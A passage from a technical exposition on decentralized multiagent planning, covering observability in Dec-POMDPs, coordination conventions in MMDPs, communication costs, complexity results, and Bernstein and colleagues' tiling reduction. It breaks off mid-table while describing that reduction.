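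In the trash can example, the heavy can is equally likely to be full or empty at the start, and the two robots have two steps. With independent sensors that are each right 80% of the time, they earn at most 4.75. If only the first robot gets a perfect sensor, the two readings together identify the state, but the second robot still cannot be sure whether the can is full, and the team still earns at most 4.75. If both robots have perfect sensors, they can wait one step and then lift exactly when the can is full, which earns 0.65 × 10 = 6.5.

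| Sensors | Joint test | Individual test | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot has its own, both 80% accurate | fails | fails | 4.75 |
| One perfect, one 80% accurate | passes | fails | 4.75 |
| Both robots read the same 80% accurate sensor | fails | fails | 4.85 |
| Both perfect | passes | passes | 6.5 |

The two tests are easy to confuse because better sensors can make a team pass both. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) describes two rescuers who each get a signal about which of two doors hides a victim. If each signal is right 80% of the time, two signals for the left door raise the probability that the victim is there to only 0.94, so the team fails the joint test. Garrido-Merchán notes that the team would pass with perfect signals, and uses this change to illustrate the step from a general Dec-POMDP to a jointly observed one. But with perfect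 signals, each rescuer knows the door from its own signal, so the team also passes the individual test and its problem is much easier.

Some authors also use "fully observed" more loosely than the definition allows. Goldman and Zilberstein write that agents whose observations depend on each other can "in some sense" obtain full observability. In their example, some locations have room for only one robot, so a robot in such a location knows that its partner is somewhere else. On the 2-by-2 grid, the partner could still be in any of the other three cells. Goldman and Zilberstein also call a problem locally fully observable when each agent knows its own part of the state, such as its own position, but they warn that this is not full observability. Oliehoek and Amato describe full observability as a case where each agent sees "the same observation or state". Seeing the same observation is not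 enough, as the third row of the table shows. Two robots that read the same faulty sensor have the same information but don't know whether the can is full, so their problem is a POMDP.

Another formulation, in Melo, Spaan and Witwicki's *Exploiting Sparse Interactions for Optimizing Communication in Dec-MDPs*, requires that for each individual observation, some state has probability 1 given that observation. This condition is slightly weaker than Goldman and Zilberstein's if some states can never occur, because it allows a sensor to confuse a possible state with an impossible one.

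### Reducing the team to one controller

A fully observed Dec-POMDP reduces to a multiagent Markov decision process (MMDP), which is an MDP whose actions are joint actions. Boutilier (1996) described this model in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*. To prove that the team loses nothing by being decentralized, one can compare the team with an imaginary controller that sees everything and chooses every agent's action.

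The controller does at least as well as the team. It sees whatever the agents see, so it can imitate any joint policy.

The controller also has an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the step. Backward induction finds it. Set $V_h(s) = 0$ and then, for $t = h-1, \dots, 0$, compute

$$V_t(s) = \max_{a \in A}\Big[R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s')\Big]$$

Let $\delta_t(s)$ be a joint action that attains the maximum. No policy can earn more than $V_t(s)$ on average from state $s$ at step $t$, even if it uses the whole history or chooses actions at random. This holds at the last step because only the immediate reward counts there. For an earlier step, suppose the bound holds at the next step. Then each joint action earns at most its expression in brackets, and a random choice among joint actions earns at most an average of these expressions, which cannot exceed the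 largest, $V_t(s)$.

The team can match the controller. Before the run, the planner gives each agent $i$ its own entry $\delta_{i,t}(s)$ of the joint action for every state and step. At step $t$, agent $i$ works out the state from its observation and plays

$$\delta_{i,t}\big(F_i(o_{i,t})\big)$$

Every agent identifies the correct state, so their joint action is $\delta_t(s_t)$. States and rewards then have the same probabilities as under the controller, so the team earns the same expected total reward. No joint policy can earn more than the controller in expectation, so this one is optimal.

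Only the last part of the proof uses full observation. In a team that passes only the joint test, the function $J$ gives the state, but no agent has all of $J$'s inputs. The agents also have to see or know the starting state, because otherwise they cannot match the controller's first action.

A fully observed agent therefore does not need to remember past observations, which makes planning much easier. Over three steps on the grid, a robot with 16 possible observations per step has 16 + 256 + 4,096 = 4,368 possible observation histories. If it can choose any of five actions after each history, it has $5^{4368}$ possible policies. Backward induction evaluates only 16 × 25 = 400 combinations of state and joint action per step, or 1,200 in all.

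Pynadath and Tambe prove that deciding whether a fully observed team can earn at least a given total reward is P-complete, as it is for a single agent with an MDP. This means the problem is among the hardest that can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the input. The result holds whatever messages the agents can send, because each agent already sees the full state.

Some teams can match the controller without passing the test. Moves in the grid never fail, so if the robots start in known cells, each can work out both positions from the joint policy without seeing anything.

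### Solving the grid

At the last step, the value is −1 if the robots are apart and 0 if they are together, whatever they do. One step earlier, robots that are apart receive −1 and will receive another −1 unless they meet. They can always meet in one move. If they are in neighboring cells, one moves and the other stays. If they are in opposite corners, both move to the same one of the two cells between them. So the value when they are apart is still −1. Robots that are together can both stay, so their value is still 0. The same calculation applies at every earlier step.

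Suppose each robot starts in a random cell, independently of the other. Of the 16 equally likely states, 4 have the robots together, 8 have them in neighboring cells and 4 have them in opposite corners. They start apart in 12 of the 16, so the expected cost is 12/16 = 0.75. The horizon doesn't change this, because the robots never need more than one move.

### The table of joint actions

Backward induction takes time polynomial in the size of the input, but the input can be very large because it lists a reward and transition probabilities for every joint action. Ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10}$ = 9,765,625 joint actions. Ten robots on the 2-by-2 grid would also have $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 states, giving about $10^{13}$ combinations of state and joint action per step. Oliehoek and Amato therefore describe the solution as efficient for a particular, typically small, number of agents.

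Guestrin, Koller and Parr, in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, also treat the team as one large MDP, but they describe it using separate variables and the links between them, and they approximate the value function. This can greatly reduce computation if the value is a sum of terms that each involve only a few agents. Suppose ten robots with five actions each stand in a line, and each term depends on the actions of two neighbors. A planner can first find the first robot's best action for each action of the second, then the second robot's best action for each action of the third, and so on. This takes 9 × 25 = 225 evaluations and a final comparison of five numbers. As Goldman and Zilberstein point out, the work still grows exponentially with the width of the graph that connects agents whose actions depend on each other, so the method helps little if every agent affects every other.

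Improving one agent's action at a time takes less computation, since one pass over ten agents compares only 50 actions per state. But it can stop at a joint action that isn't the best one, as it can with the trash-can robots.

### Two equally good places to meet

Suppose Robot 1 is in the top left corner and Robot 2 in the bottom right. They can meet in the top right cell if Robot 1 moves right and Robot 2 moves up, or in the bottom left cell if Robot 1 moves down and Robot 2 moves left. Both joint actions are optimal. But if Robot 1 heads for the top right and Robot 2 for the bottom left, they end up in opposite corners again.

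If each robot tosses its own coin to choose a cell, they meet with probability 1/2 and otherwise face the same problem again. The expected number of steps $N$ satisfies $N = 1 + N/2$, so they need two steps on average, compared with one if they follow an agreed rule.

Neighboring robots have a similar problem, because either could be the one to move. If both stay they remain apart, and if both move they swap places. If they decide by coin toss, they again take two steps on average to meet. From random starts, robots that settle every such choice by coin toss take 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 steps on average in a long run, twice the optimal number. Even robots that have already met need a rule, because moving together to a neighboring cell is as good as staying.

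Boutilier studied this coordination problem in MMDPs. The problem arises when the agents work out or learn their policies separately, and each knows what is optimal for the team but not which optimum the others have chosen. It does not contradict the proof, because the planner in the proof picks one optimal joint action for each state and gives every agent its part.

Garrido-Merchán goes further and calls the reduction exact only when execution is centralized. That is too strong for a Dec-POMDP, because the planner can give the agents their policies beforehand and they can then act without a controller. But Garrido-Merchán is right that some of the controller's optimal policies don't split into separate policies. For example, the controller can toss one coin and send both robots to the same random cell. Two robots tossing separate coins can't do this, although they could if they carried the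 same list of random numbers.

A mismatch on the grid adds one extra step, but it can do much more harm elsewhere. Melo and colleagues describe two robots that must pass through a narrow doorway from opposite sides. When both are near it, one should stop and let the other through, and the joint policy determines which one. In their experiments, two robots that stand in such a spot together lose 20 points, while a robot earns 10 for reaching its goal, and their next moves fail twice as often. Away from the doorway, neither robot needs to know where the other is. When one robot received a penalty of 0.3 each time it asked for its partner's position, it asked only near the doorway.

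### Conventions and learning

A designer can impose a convention such as "meet in the upper cell." This works for robots in opposite corners, but it doesn't specify which robot should move when both are in the same row. The convention "Robot 2 comes to Robot 1" covers that case.

A fixed ordering works for every MMDP. The designer numbers the agents and puts each agent's actions in order. Each agent then computes all the optimal joint actions, keeps those in which agent 1's action comes earliest, breaks any remaining ties by agent 2's action, and so on. With the order up, down, left, right, stay, Robot 1 in the top left corner prefers moving down to moving right, so both robots head for the bottom left. The robots don't need to exchange messages, but they need the same model, the same ordering and agreement on which joint actions are tied. A rounding error in one robot's values could still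 lead them to choose different cells.

The robots can also learn a convention by choosing at random until they meet, then repeating whatever worked in that state. In each of the 12 states where they are apart, they can expect one failure before their first success, so learning takes 12 extra steps on average over many runs. Boutilier likewise breaks coordination into separate problems for individual states. He also considers how agents could generalize a convention from some states to others, which would reduce the number of failures.

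Until the agents have settled on a convention, the MMDP's values are too optimistic. Suppose Robot 1 has a button that ends the task for a total cost of 1.5. According to the MMDP, Robot 1 should never press it, because the robots can meet at a cost of 1. But if they are still choosing cells at random, meeting costs 2 on average, and Robot 1 should press the button at once. In *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, Boutilier (1999) deals with this by adding the state of the coordination mechanism to the state of the world. In this example, the added state would record whether the robots have already agreed on a cell. Agents can then weigh the risk of miscoordination and avoid situations where it is too high.

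Learning can also fail when there is only one optimum. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier distinguish learners that ignore their partners from learners that estimate the value of joint actions and their partners' strategies. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with a single state, in which each agent has three actions and both receive the reward in the table.

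| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Agent plays B | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent plays C | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A controller would choose A for both agents and earn 10. But early in training, a partner may still be trying all three actions equally often. Against such a partner, A earns −3.33 on average, B earns −4.67 and C earns 1.33. Two agents that each learn from these averages settle on C and earn 4, and neither can then gain by switching alone.

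Knowing the whole table would not prevent this. An agent that expects its partner to choose at random still does best with C. If the partner divides its other choices equally between B and C, the agent should choose A only if it thinks the partner will choose A with probability above 0.55. Researchers have tried to make learners more optimistic, for example by having them raise their estimates after good outcomes faster than they lower them after bad ones, or ignore some of the worst outcomes. Garrido-Merchán regards these methods as ways of steering agents towards a better equilibrium, and notes that no convergence theorem justifies them.

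### Partners that did not train together

Suppose one team of robots has learned to meet in the upper cell when they start in opposite corners, and another team has learned to meet in the lower cell. Each convention is optimal within its own team. If a robot from the first team starts in the top left corner and a robot from the second starts in the bottom right, the first moves to the top right and the second to the bottom left. At the next step both move back, and they repeat these moves without ever meeting. Over ten steps their total penalty is 10, while two robots choosing by coin toss would average just under 2.

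Both robots see the whole state, but neither knows its partner's policy. If a robot knew the fixed rule its partner used to choose actions from the state, it would face an ordinary MDP and could compute its best response. When it doesn't know the rule, the rule acts as a hidden part of the state, and the partner's past moves are evidence about it, so memory becomes useful again. For example, if the first robot thinks its partner is equally likely to follow either convention, it can try the upper cell and switch to the lower one if they miss each other, for an expected cost of 1.5. But if the partner is learning too, its rule may change between runs, and the first robot's estimates can go out of date.

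A single message naming a cell would solve the problem if both robots understood it. Pynadath and Tambe showed that messages add nothing under full observation, but their result concerns teams that can already agree on the best joint policy. Without a message, the robots can fail even if both try to adapt. If each switches to the other's convention after the first miss, they miss each other again.

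## Two robots that each see only their own position: jointly but not fully observed

In this version, each robot on the 2-by-2 grid sees only its own cell. The other rules are the same, so the team still receives a penalty of 1 for each step that begins with the robots apart. The two observations together determine the state, which is the pair of positions, but neither observation does so alone.

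Goldman and Zilberstein call a problem jointly fully observable, or a decentralized MDP (Dec-MDP), if a function $J$ gives the state from all the agents' observations together. On the grid, $J$ pairs the two robots' cells. If the state also included something neither robot could sense, such as rough ground that slows them down, no such function would exist, and the problem would be a Dec-POMDP but not a Dec-MDP.

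### Meeting without seeing each other

Robots that see both positions can always meet in one move, with an expected cost of 0.75 from random starts. If each robot sees only its own position, they can agree beforehand on a corner to meet in. For example, both could go to the top left and stay there, with a robot that starts in the bottom right going up first.

The robots start apart with probability 12/16. After one move, a robot is in the top right if it started in the bottom right, and in the top left if it started in any other cell. So they are apart only if exactly one of them started in the bottom right, which has probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 6/16. After two moves both are in the top left. The expected cost is 12/16 + 6/16 = 1.125.

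No joint policy does better. The cost of the first step is 12/16 whatever the robots do. A robot can reach any given cell within one move from only three of the four starting cells, so after one move it is in that cell with probability at most 3/4. The probability that both robots are in the same cell is then at most 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 10/16, so they are apart with probability at least 6/16.

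Robots that see nothing can still meet. Each has to follow a fixed sequence of actions, called an open-loop plan. If both go left and then up, they end up in the top left corner wherever they start, because the walls stop them from going further. After the first move, each is in the left column, equally likely to be in the upper or lower cell, so they are apart with probability 1/2. The expected cost is 12/16 + 8/16 = 1.25. No open-loop plan does better, because a fixed action brings at most two starting cells together, so after one move a robot is in any given cell with probability at most 1/2.

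| What each robot sees | Best plan | Cost of first step | Cost of second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positions | meet in one move | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Its own position | head for the agreed corner | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.125 |
| Nothing | left, then up | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The cost is 0.5 higher for blind robots than for robots that see everything, and letting each robot see its own position lowers it by only 0.125. To remove the remaining 0.375, each robot must also know its partner's position before choosing its first move. If the robots learned each other's positions one step late, the cost would still be 1.125, because they would choose their first moves without this information.

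### Robots that do not affect each other

The running example in Goldman and Zilberstein, "Meeting under Uncertainty", is a larger version of this problem in which moves can fail. It is easier than most Dec-MDPs, because neither robot affects where the other goes or what it sees. Only the reward connects them. Goldman and Zilberstein describe such problems with conditions on a state that splits into one part per agent, $s = (s_1, s_2)$:

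- *Independent transitions*: the next value of an agent's own part depends only on that part's current value and the agent's own action, so $\Pr(s_1' \mid s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2, s_2') = \Pr(s_1' \mid s_1, a_1)$, and likewise for agent 2. Two robots that push the same obstacle from opposite sides violate this condition.
- *Independent observations*: what an agent observes depends only on its own part and its own action, so $\Pr(o_1 \mid s, a, s', o_2) = \Pr(o_1 \mid s_1, a_1, s_1')$, and likewise for agent 2. Robots that carry flashlights can violate it, because one robot's light changes what the other sees.
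- *Local full observability*: each agent has a function $L_i : \Omega_i \to S_i$ that gives its own part from its observation. A robot with an unreliable position sensor violates it.

Goldman and Zilberstein prove that a Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations is always locally fully observable. The two robots' observations together determine both positions, but neither robot's observation gives any information about where the other is. Each robot's own observation must therefore determine its position, given its previous position and action.

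### Why the current cell and the time are enough

In a Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations, each agent has an optimal policy that uses only its current local state and the step number. When the partner's policy is fixed, a robot could use its history only to work out its own position or its partner's. It can already see its own position, and its history contains no information about its partner because nothing the partner does affects the robot's moves or observations. So all histories that end in the same cell at the same step leave the robot with the same options and the same prediction about its partner, and one action is best for all of them.

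The robot needs to know the current time step because its partner's likely position changes over time. A partner that heads for the top left corner of the small grid is there with probability 1/4 at the start, 3/4 after one move and 1 after two.

In *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search*, Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec (2012) give a proof that works backwards from the last time step. Its central step is $\Pr(h_2 \mid h_1) = \Pr(h_2)$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two agents' histories. Goldman and Zilberstein had assumed that the partner also ignores its history. The newer proof does not, so it also shows that the agents gain nothing when both use their histories at once.

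The equation also requires the robots' starting positions to be independent or known. If both robots always started together in a randomly chosen cell, each would know its partner's starting cell from its own, and remembering that cell could help later.

Ignoring the history makes policies much smaller. Over three steps on the 2-by-2 grid, a robot has 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 possible observation histories and $5^{84}$, or about 5 × 10⁵⁸, policies. If it uses only its cell and the step, it has 4 × 3 = 12 situations to plan for and $5^{12}$ = 244,140,625 policies.

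### How far the complexity falls

Four complexity classes help describe how hard it is to decide whether some joint policy earns at least a given total reward. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though they may take much longer than polynomial time. NEXP is like NP, but the solution may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Each class contains the ones before it, and NEXP is provably larger than NP. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

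Bernstein and colleagues used a tiling puzzle to prove that Dec-MDPs in general are NEXP-complete, so joint observability alone does not make planning easier in the worst case. Goldman and Zilberstein show that the problem becomes NP-complete when transitions and observations are independent. The planner can then write each agent's policy as a table with one entry per local state and step, and compute the value of a pair of tables in polynomial time. Finding the best pair is still hard because the best table for one agent depends on the other's. The problem can be NP-hard even when two agents make only one decision each.

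The problem becomes P-complete if the agents also have a single goal state and all their actions have the same cost, except waiting at the goal, which has zero cost. For example, two rovers may have to return to their lander and receive a bonus if both are there at the end. Each rover can then find its own quickest route by solving an ordinary MDP.

If there are several possible meeting places, the planner can compute the best routes to each and choose the best place. But a rover delayed by failed moves might do better to switch to another place, and Goldman and Zilberstein guarantee an optimal plan only when switching never helps. Without the independence conditions, goal-oriented Dec-MDPs are still NEXP-complete.

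Goldman and Zilberstein conjecture that agents need their full histories if the problem is not jointly observed, even when transitions and observations are independent. They left open whether that case is easier than NEXP.

NP-complete problems can still be too large to solve in practice. According to Dibangoye and colleagues, earlier exact methods for independent Dec-MDPs could handle at most two agents. Their method solved problems with up to ten.

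### Observability and communication

Pynadath and Tambe work out the complexity for different kinds of observation and different costs of messages. They assume that an agent can send its whole observation. "Costly" here covers any cost, including one so high that no agent would send a message.

| Messages | Each agent sees the state | Jointly observed | General case | Nothing observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
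| None | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Costly | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Free | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

Every entry means "complete for this class".

When each agent sees the state, the planner has to solve an MDP, and messages make no difference.

When the agents observe nothing, they have nothing to report, so messages can't help. The planner looks for the best fixed sequence of joint actions, like "left, then up". Such a sequence is short and easy to check, so the problem is in NP, but finding a good one can be as hard as any problem in NP.

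In a jointly observed problem without messages, each agent has to act on its own history, and the problem is NEXP-complete. Letting agents send messages at a penalty to the reward doesn't make the worst case easier, because the penalty may be so large that the best plan is to stay silent. It doesn't make the worst case harder either, because a policy that covers messages as well as actions still takes only exponential time to write down and check. If messages carry no penalty, every agent can broadcast its observation at every step. Each agent can then use $J$ to compute the state, so the problem becomes an MDP with joint actions.

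The general case without messages includes the jointly observed case, so it is at least as hard, and it is still in NEXP. Adding costly messages doesn't change this, for the same reasons as before. With free messages, the agents can pool their observations, but these may not determine the state. The team then faces a POMDP, and finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete.

The results for free messages depend on the agents sharing all their observations. Pynadath and Tambe prove that doing so yields at least as much reward as any other way of using free messages. An agent that knows all the observations can work out what each teammate would have sent under any other communication policy, even one with silence or lies. It can then act as it would have acted under that policy.

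Pynadath and Tambe also advise designers to add sensors until a problem is jointly observed, because this reduces its complexity. According to their table, it does so only when messages are free. Otherwise, the general and jointly observed cases are both NEXP-complete. Removing sensors until the agents see nothing also reduces the complexity, from NEXP to NP, but Pynadath and Tambe point out that this lowers the team's expected reward. On the small grid, it would raise the expected cost from 1.125 to 1.25.

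### When a message is worth its price

Suppose the two robots can tell each other their positions before they move. The exchange happens if either robot asks for it, and it reduces the team's reward by $c$ once. This is one of the cost models that Goldman and Zilberstein describe.

If the robots always tell each other their positions at the start, they can meet in one move, for an expected cost of $0.75 + c$. This is better than silently heading for the agreed corner only if $c$ is below 0.375.

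They can do better if each robot asks only when it starts in the bottom right, the one cell from which it can't reach the top left in one move. At least one robot starts there with probability 7/16. If a robot asks, both learn the state and can meet in one move. If neither asks, each knows from the silence that its partner is not in the bottom right, and both reach the top left within one move. The expected cost is $0.75 + 7c/16$, which is below 1.125 when $c$ is less than 6/7 (about 0.86).

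Goldman and Zilberstein prove that when a problem is jointly observed and every message carries the same penalty, the agents lose nothing by sending only their latest observations, since these together identify the state. If longer messages carry larger penalties, it may be better to send less, such as one coordinate instead of two.

Deciding when to communicate is the difficult part, but the independence conditions help here too. If transitions and observations are independent, an agent needs to know only the state at the last exchange, its own current local state and the time, and the problem stays NP-complete.

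More recent work looks for other conditions that make problems tractable when communication carries a penalty. In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, Liu, You and Zhang (2026) show that jointly optimizing agents' actions and what they share is intractable in general. They then study "quasi-classical" problems, in which, roughly, an agent whose information depends on another agent's action also knows what that other agent knew when it acted. A penalty for sharing can make even these problems intractable unless further conditions hold. For several kinds of problems that meet all the conditions, their algorithms run in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

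### Robots that can share information only at some times

In Pynadath and Tambe's table, agents can send messages either at every step or never. Real robots may have a connection in some places and not in others. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) adds this kind of partial connection to the Dec-POMDP.

Their model gives each agent $i$ a waiting time $\tau_i$ until it can next share information. A function $F$ gives the waiting times' probabilities, which can depend on the state and the team's actions. Agents with $\tau_i = 0$ put their memories on a shared blackboard, and a common policy $\pi_c$ maps the blackboard's contents to their actions. Every other agent follows its own policy $\pi_i$, based on its own history and whatever it last read from the blackboard. Some agents can therefore act jointly while others act alone, and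 the groups can change at every step.

The name comes from semi-Markov models, in which the time between decisions is random. The earlier *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011) also used such a model for communication. Each agent follows its own course of action over several steps until at least one of them communicates, which interrupts the other. These agents choose when to communicate, whereas agents in the newer model may have to move somewhere before they can.

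The best place for the robots to meet depends on where they can communicate. On the small grid, suppose they can share their positions only when both are in the bottom row. If they start there, they can meet in one move. Otherwise, they should head for an agreed corner in the top row, such as the top left. They are then apart after one move only if one started in the bottom right and the other in the top row, which has probability 4/16, so the expected cost falls from 1.125 to 1. If they agreed on a bottom corner instead, the cost would stay at 1.125, because robots that both start in the bottom row would meet there in one move even without sharing their positions.

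Al-Husseini and colleagues prove that their semi-decentralized model is equivalent to the Dec-POMDP, to the pooled problem, and to models with delayed or costly messages. Each can be rewritten as any of the others, but they need not be equally hard. To turn a semi-decentralized problem into a pooled one, they add the agents' whole histories to the observations, which can make the problem exponentially larger. The semi-decentralized problem is NEXP-complete, like the Dec-POMDP.

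Their algorithm, RS-SDA\*, builds an optimal policy one decision at a time. It keeps a list of unfinished policies, each with an optimistic estimate of the reward it could lead to, and always extends the one with the highest estimate. When a complete policy reaches the top of the list, no unfinished one can beat it. When the agents share all their information, the algorithm saves time by choosing a joint action for each belief, as in a POMDP. It also merges histories when doing so doesn't reduce the achievable reward.

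One of their tests takes place on a 2-by-2 grid on Mars. Each of two robots sees its own cell and whether the team has already done an experiment there. Two of the cells need one robot to take a sample, and the other two need both robots to drill at the same time. Al-Husseini and colleagues compare different rules for when the robots can share what they have seen:

| When the robots can share | Four steps | Five steps | Six steps |
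|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10.18 | 13.27 | 18.62 |
| Both on the right side of the grid | 10.18 | 14.29 | 20.06 |
| Both at or next to the same unfinished sampling site | 10.55 | 13.27 | 18.62 |
| Both at or next to the same unfinished drilling site | 10.87 | 14.39 | 20.06 |
| Always | 10.87 | 14.39 | 20.07 |

Sharing near drilling sites helps almost as much as sharing everywhere, probably because the robots have to drill together. Sharing near sampling sites, where one robot is enough, helps only with four steps.

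The value of sharing also varied between their other tests. When two robots pushed boxes, sharing in a single square of the grid was as good as sharing everywhere. Two firefighters who could share only while working on the same house did no better than without sharing, but even constant sharing would have helped them little.

In a medical evacuation, an aircraft and a ship had to pick up a patient together and deliver the patient to a hospital. They could share information only when one had arrived at a site and the other was one cell away. With seven steps, the team's value was 6.36, compared with 3.27 without sharing and 6.62 with constant sharing. With six steps, all three values were about 3.2, the reward for a pickup alone minus the time penalty.

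In the tiger problem, the agents could share their histories with probability 0.75 after both had listened. Over ten steps, this raised their expected reward from 15.18 to 34.72, compared with 60.51 if they could always share. The appendix gives the accuracy of listening as 0.75, but the experiments probably used the standard 0.85. At 0.75, even agents that always shared would earn at most about 30 over eight steps, but Al-Husseini and colleagues report 47.72.

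## A tiling puzzle: why separate observations make planning so hard

Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete by turning a puzzle about tiling a huge board into a planning problem for two agents. Each agent must have an answer for each of exponentially many histories, and its answers must fit those of a partner whose history it doesn't know.

### From the best policy to a yes-or-no question

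Complexity theorists classify yes-or-no questions, so they ask whether some joint policy has a value of at least a threshold $K$. For two steps of the tiger problem, the answer is yes for $K = -4$ and no for $K = -3$. Finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering this question. Asking it repeatedly with different values of $K$ also gives the best value. Over three steps, the total reward lies between −303 and 60, and each answer can halve the range, so 19 questions give the best value to within 0.001.

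The key measure is how fast the running time grows with the length of the problem's description, which for a Dec-POMDP consists mostly of the tables of probabilities and rewards. A polynomial running time grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. For a length of 60, the third power is 216,000, while the exponential $2^{60}$ is about 10¹⁸.

P stands for polynomial time and PSPACE for polynomial memory. A computer can reuse its memory, so a problem in PSPACE may take exponential time. EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, lies between PSPACE and NEXP.

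NEXP is the class of problems that an imaginary machine can solve in exponential time by guessing a solution, such as a good joint policy, and checking it. A real computer that tries every possible guess in turn may need doubly exponential time.

Theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXP, and therefore smaller than NEXP. They believe that P is smaller than PSPACE and that EXP is smaller than NEXP, but have proved neither.

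Theorists use reductions to compare how hard two problems are. A reduction from problem A to problem B is an efficient procedure that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so any method for solving B can also be used to solve A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

### One agent and two

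| Problem, with a short finite horizon | Complete for | Is there a polynomial-time method? |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | P | yes |
| POMDP | PSPACE | only if P = PSPACE |
| Dec-MDP, two or more agents | NEXP | no |
| Dec-POMDP, two or more agents | NEXP | no |

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the two single-agent results in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). Their hardness proof for POMDPs starts from logical formulas of the form "there is an $x_1$ such that for every $x_2$ there is an $x_3$ ...". It turns each formula into a POMDP in which the agent can reach an expected payoff of 0 exactly when the formula is true, as *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) recounts.

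Planning for a single agent needs only polynomial memory because the planner can deal with each history separately. It can follow one branch of the tree of possible histories to the end, find the best action there, pass the value back and reuse the memory for the next branch.

This fails with two agents. An agent has to act the same way whenever its own history is the same, even on branches where its partner has seen different things. So the planner has to keep a record on each branch of the choices it made on others, and that record can become exponentially long.

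### Guessing a joint policy and checking it

To show that the problem belongs to NEXP, Bernstein and colleagues have a nondeterministic machine guess a joint policy, which is a table with one action for each observation history of each agent. If the horizon is smaller than the number of states $|S|$, an agent with at least two possible observations has fewer than $|\Omega_i|^{|S|}$ histories, so the machine can write the table in exponential time.

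The machine then computes the policy's value and compares it with $K$. Because the joint policy is fixed, the machine can treat the team as a single agent that receives joint observations. It converts each of the exponentially many sequences of joint observations into a belief and evaluates the policy on the resulting MDP, whose states are beliefs. This also takes exponential time. The argument works for any fixed number of agents and for Dec-MDPs, which are a special case of Dec-POMDPs.

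### The condition on the horizon

The tiger problem has only two states, so the condition that the horizon be smaller than the number of states excludes even two steps of it. A modeler can meet the condition by adding states that the process never enters. The description stays reasonably short as long as the horizon is at most polynomial in the description's original length.

The condition matters when the horizon is much longer than that. A horizon of one million takes only 20 binary digits to write, so a short description can specify an exponentially long run. The policy table can then have doubly exponentially many entries, too many to write down in exponential time, so the same proof shows only that a guessing machine can solve the problem in doubly exponential time.

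The hardness half of the result holds without the limit on the horizon, since allowing longer horizons can't make the general problem easier. Bernstein and colleagues left open the exact complexity for arbitrary horizons. Garrido-Merchán's November 2026 table of complexity results still lists both decentralized problems as NEXP-hard in general and NEXP-complete only for horizons below the number of states.

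More is known about single agents. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proves that when an MDP's horizon is written in binary, deciding whether a given action is an optimal first action is EXP-complete, so even an agent that observes the full state has no polynomial-time method. Backward induction needs one round per step, and the values can need exponentially many digits, for example if they halve at every step. *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) finds that the complexity of single-agent problems ranges from logarithmic to exponential space, depending on the type of policy and how the model is written down.

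### The puzzle

The tiling problem has a board with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, a set of tile types, a list of the pairs that may sit side by side, and a list of the pairs that may sit one above the other. The corner cell (0, 0) must hold tile 0. The problem is to decide whether tiles can fill the whole board without breaking these rules.

The tiling problem is hard because the description gives $n$ in binary. A board with 1,024 rows has 1,048,576 cells, but writing 1,024 takes only 11 binary digits, so a solution can be exponentially longer than the problem's description. Theorists already knew that the tiling problem was NEXP-complete, so Bernstein and colleagues only had to reduce it to planning for two agents.

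In the reduction, the environment tells each agent one randomly chosen cell, and each agent names a tile for its cell. The team loses 1 only if the two answers break a rule. Agents given the same cell must name the same tile, which must be tile 0 if the cell is the corner. Agents given neighboring cells must name an allowed pair of tiles. Agents that have memorized a valid tiling never lose anything, but without one they will break a rule for some pair of cells.

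The agents must not learn how their cells are related before they answer. If they knew that the first agent's cell was directly to the left of the second's, they could always name the same allowed pair of tiles without having a tiling.

In the 2000 version, Bernstein and colleagues kept this relation in a part of the state that neither agent sees. The environment draws the two cells digit by digit, and the state records only whether the digits so far fit each possible relation. This proves the result for Dec-POMDPs with two agents, but not for Dec-MDPs, where the agents' observations together must identify the state. For Dec-MDPs, they added a third agent that sees the whole state but has only one action, so it can't use what it sees. They left the complexity of two-agent Dec-MDPs open, showing only that the problem is PSPACE-hard and in NEXP.

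### Five phases

Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein settled the two-agent case in the 2002 version. The state can't store both cells, because this would require exponentially many states, and everything it does store must be visible to at least one agent. Their solution has the agents repeat their cells to the environment after naming their tiles.

Each cell has an address of $2\log n$ binary digits (logarithms here are base 2, and $n$ is a power of two). The first half gives the column and the second half gives the row, both with the lowest digit first. The example in the table follows a run that Bernstein and colleagues give for a 4-by-4 board. For simplicity, suppose there are two tile types and neighboring tiles must differ, as on a checkerboard.

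| Phase | Steps | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 1 | The environment picks one digit of each agent's address to check later, and fixes its value. Each agent sees this for its partner's address but not for its own. | Agent 1's third digit will be 1, and agent 2's second digit will be 1. |
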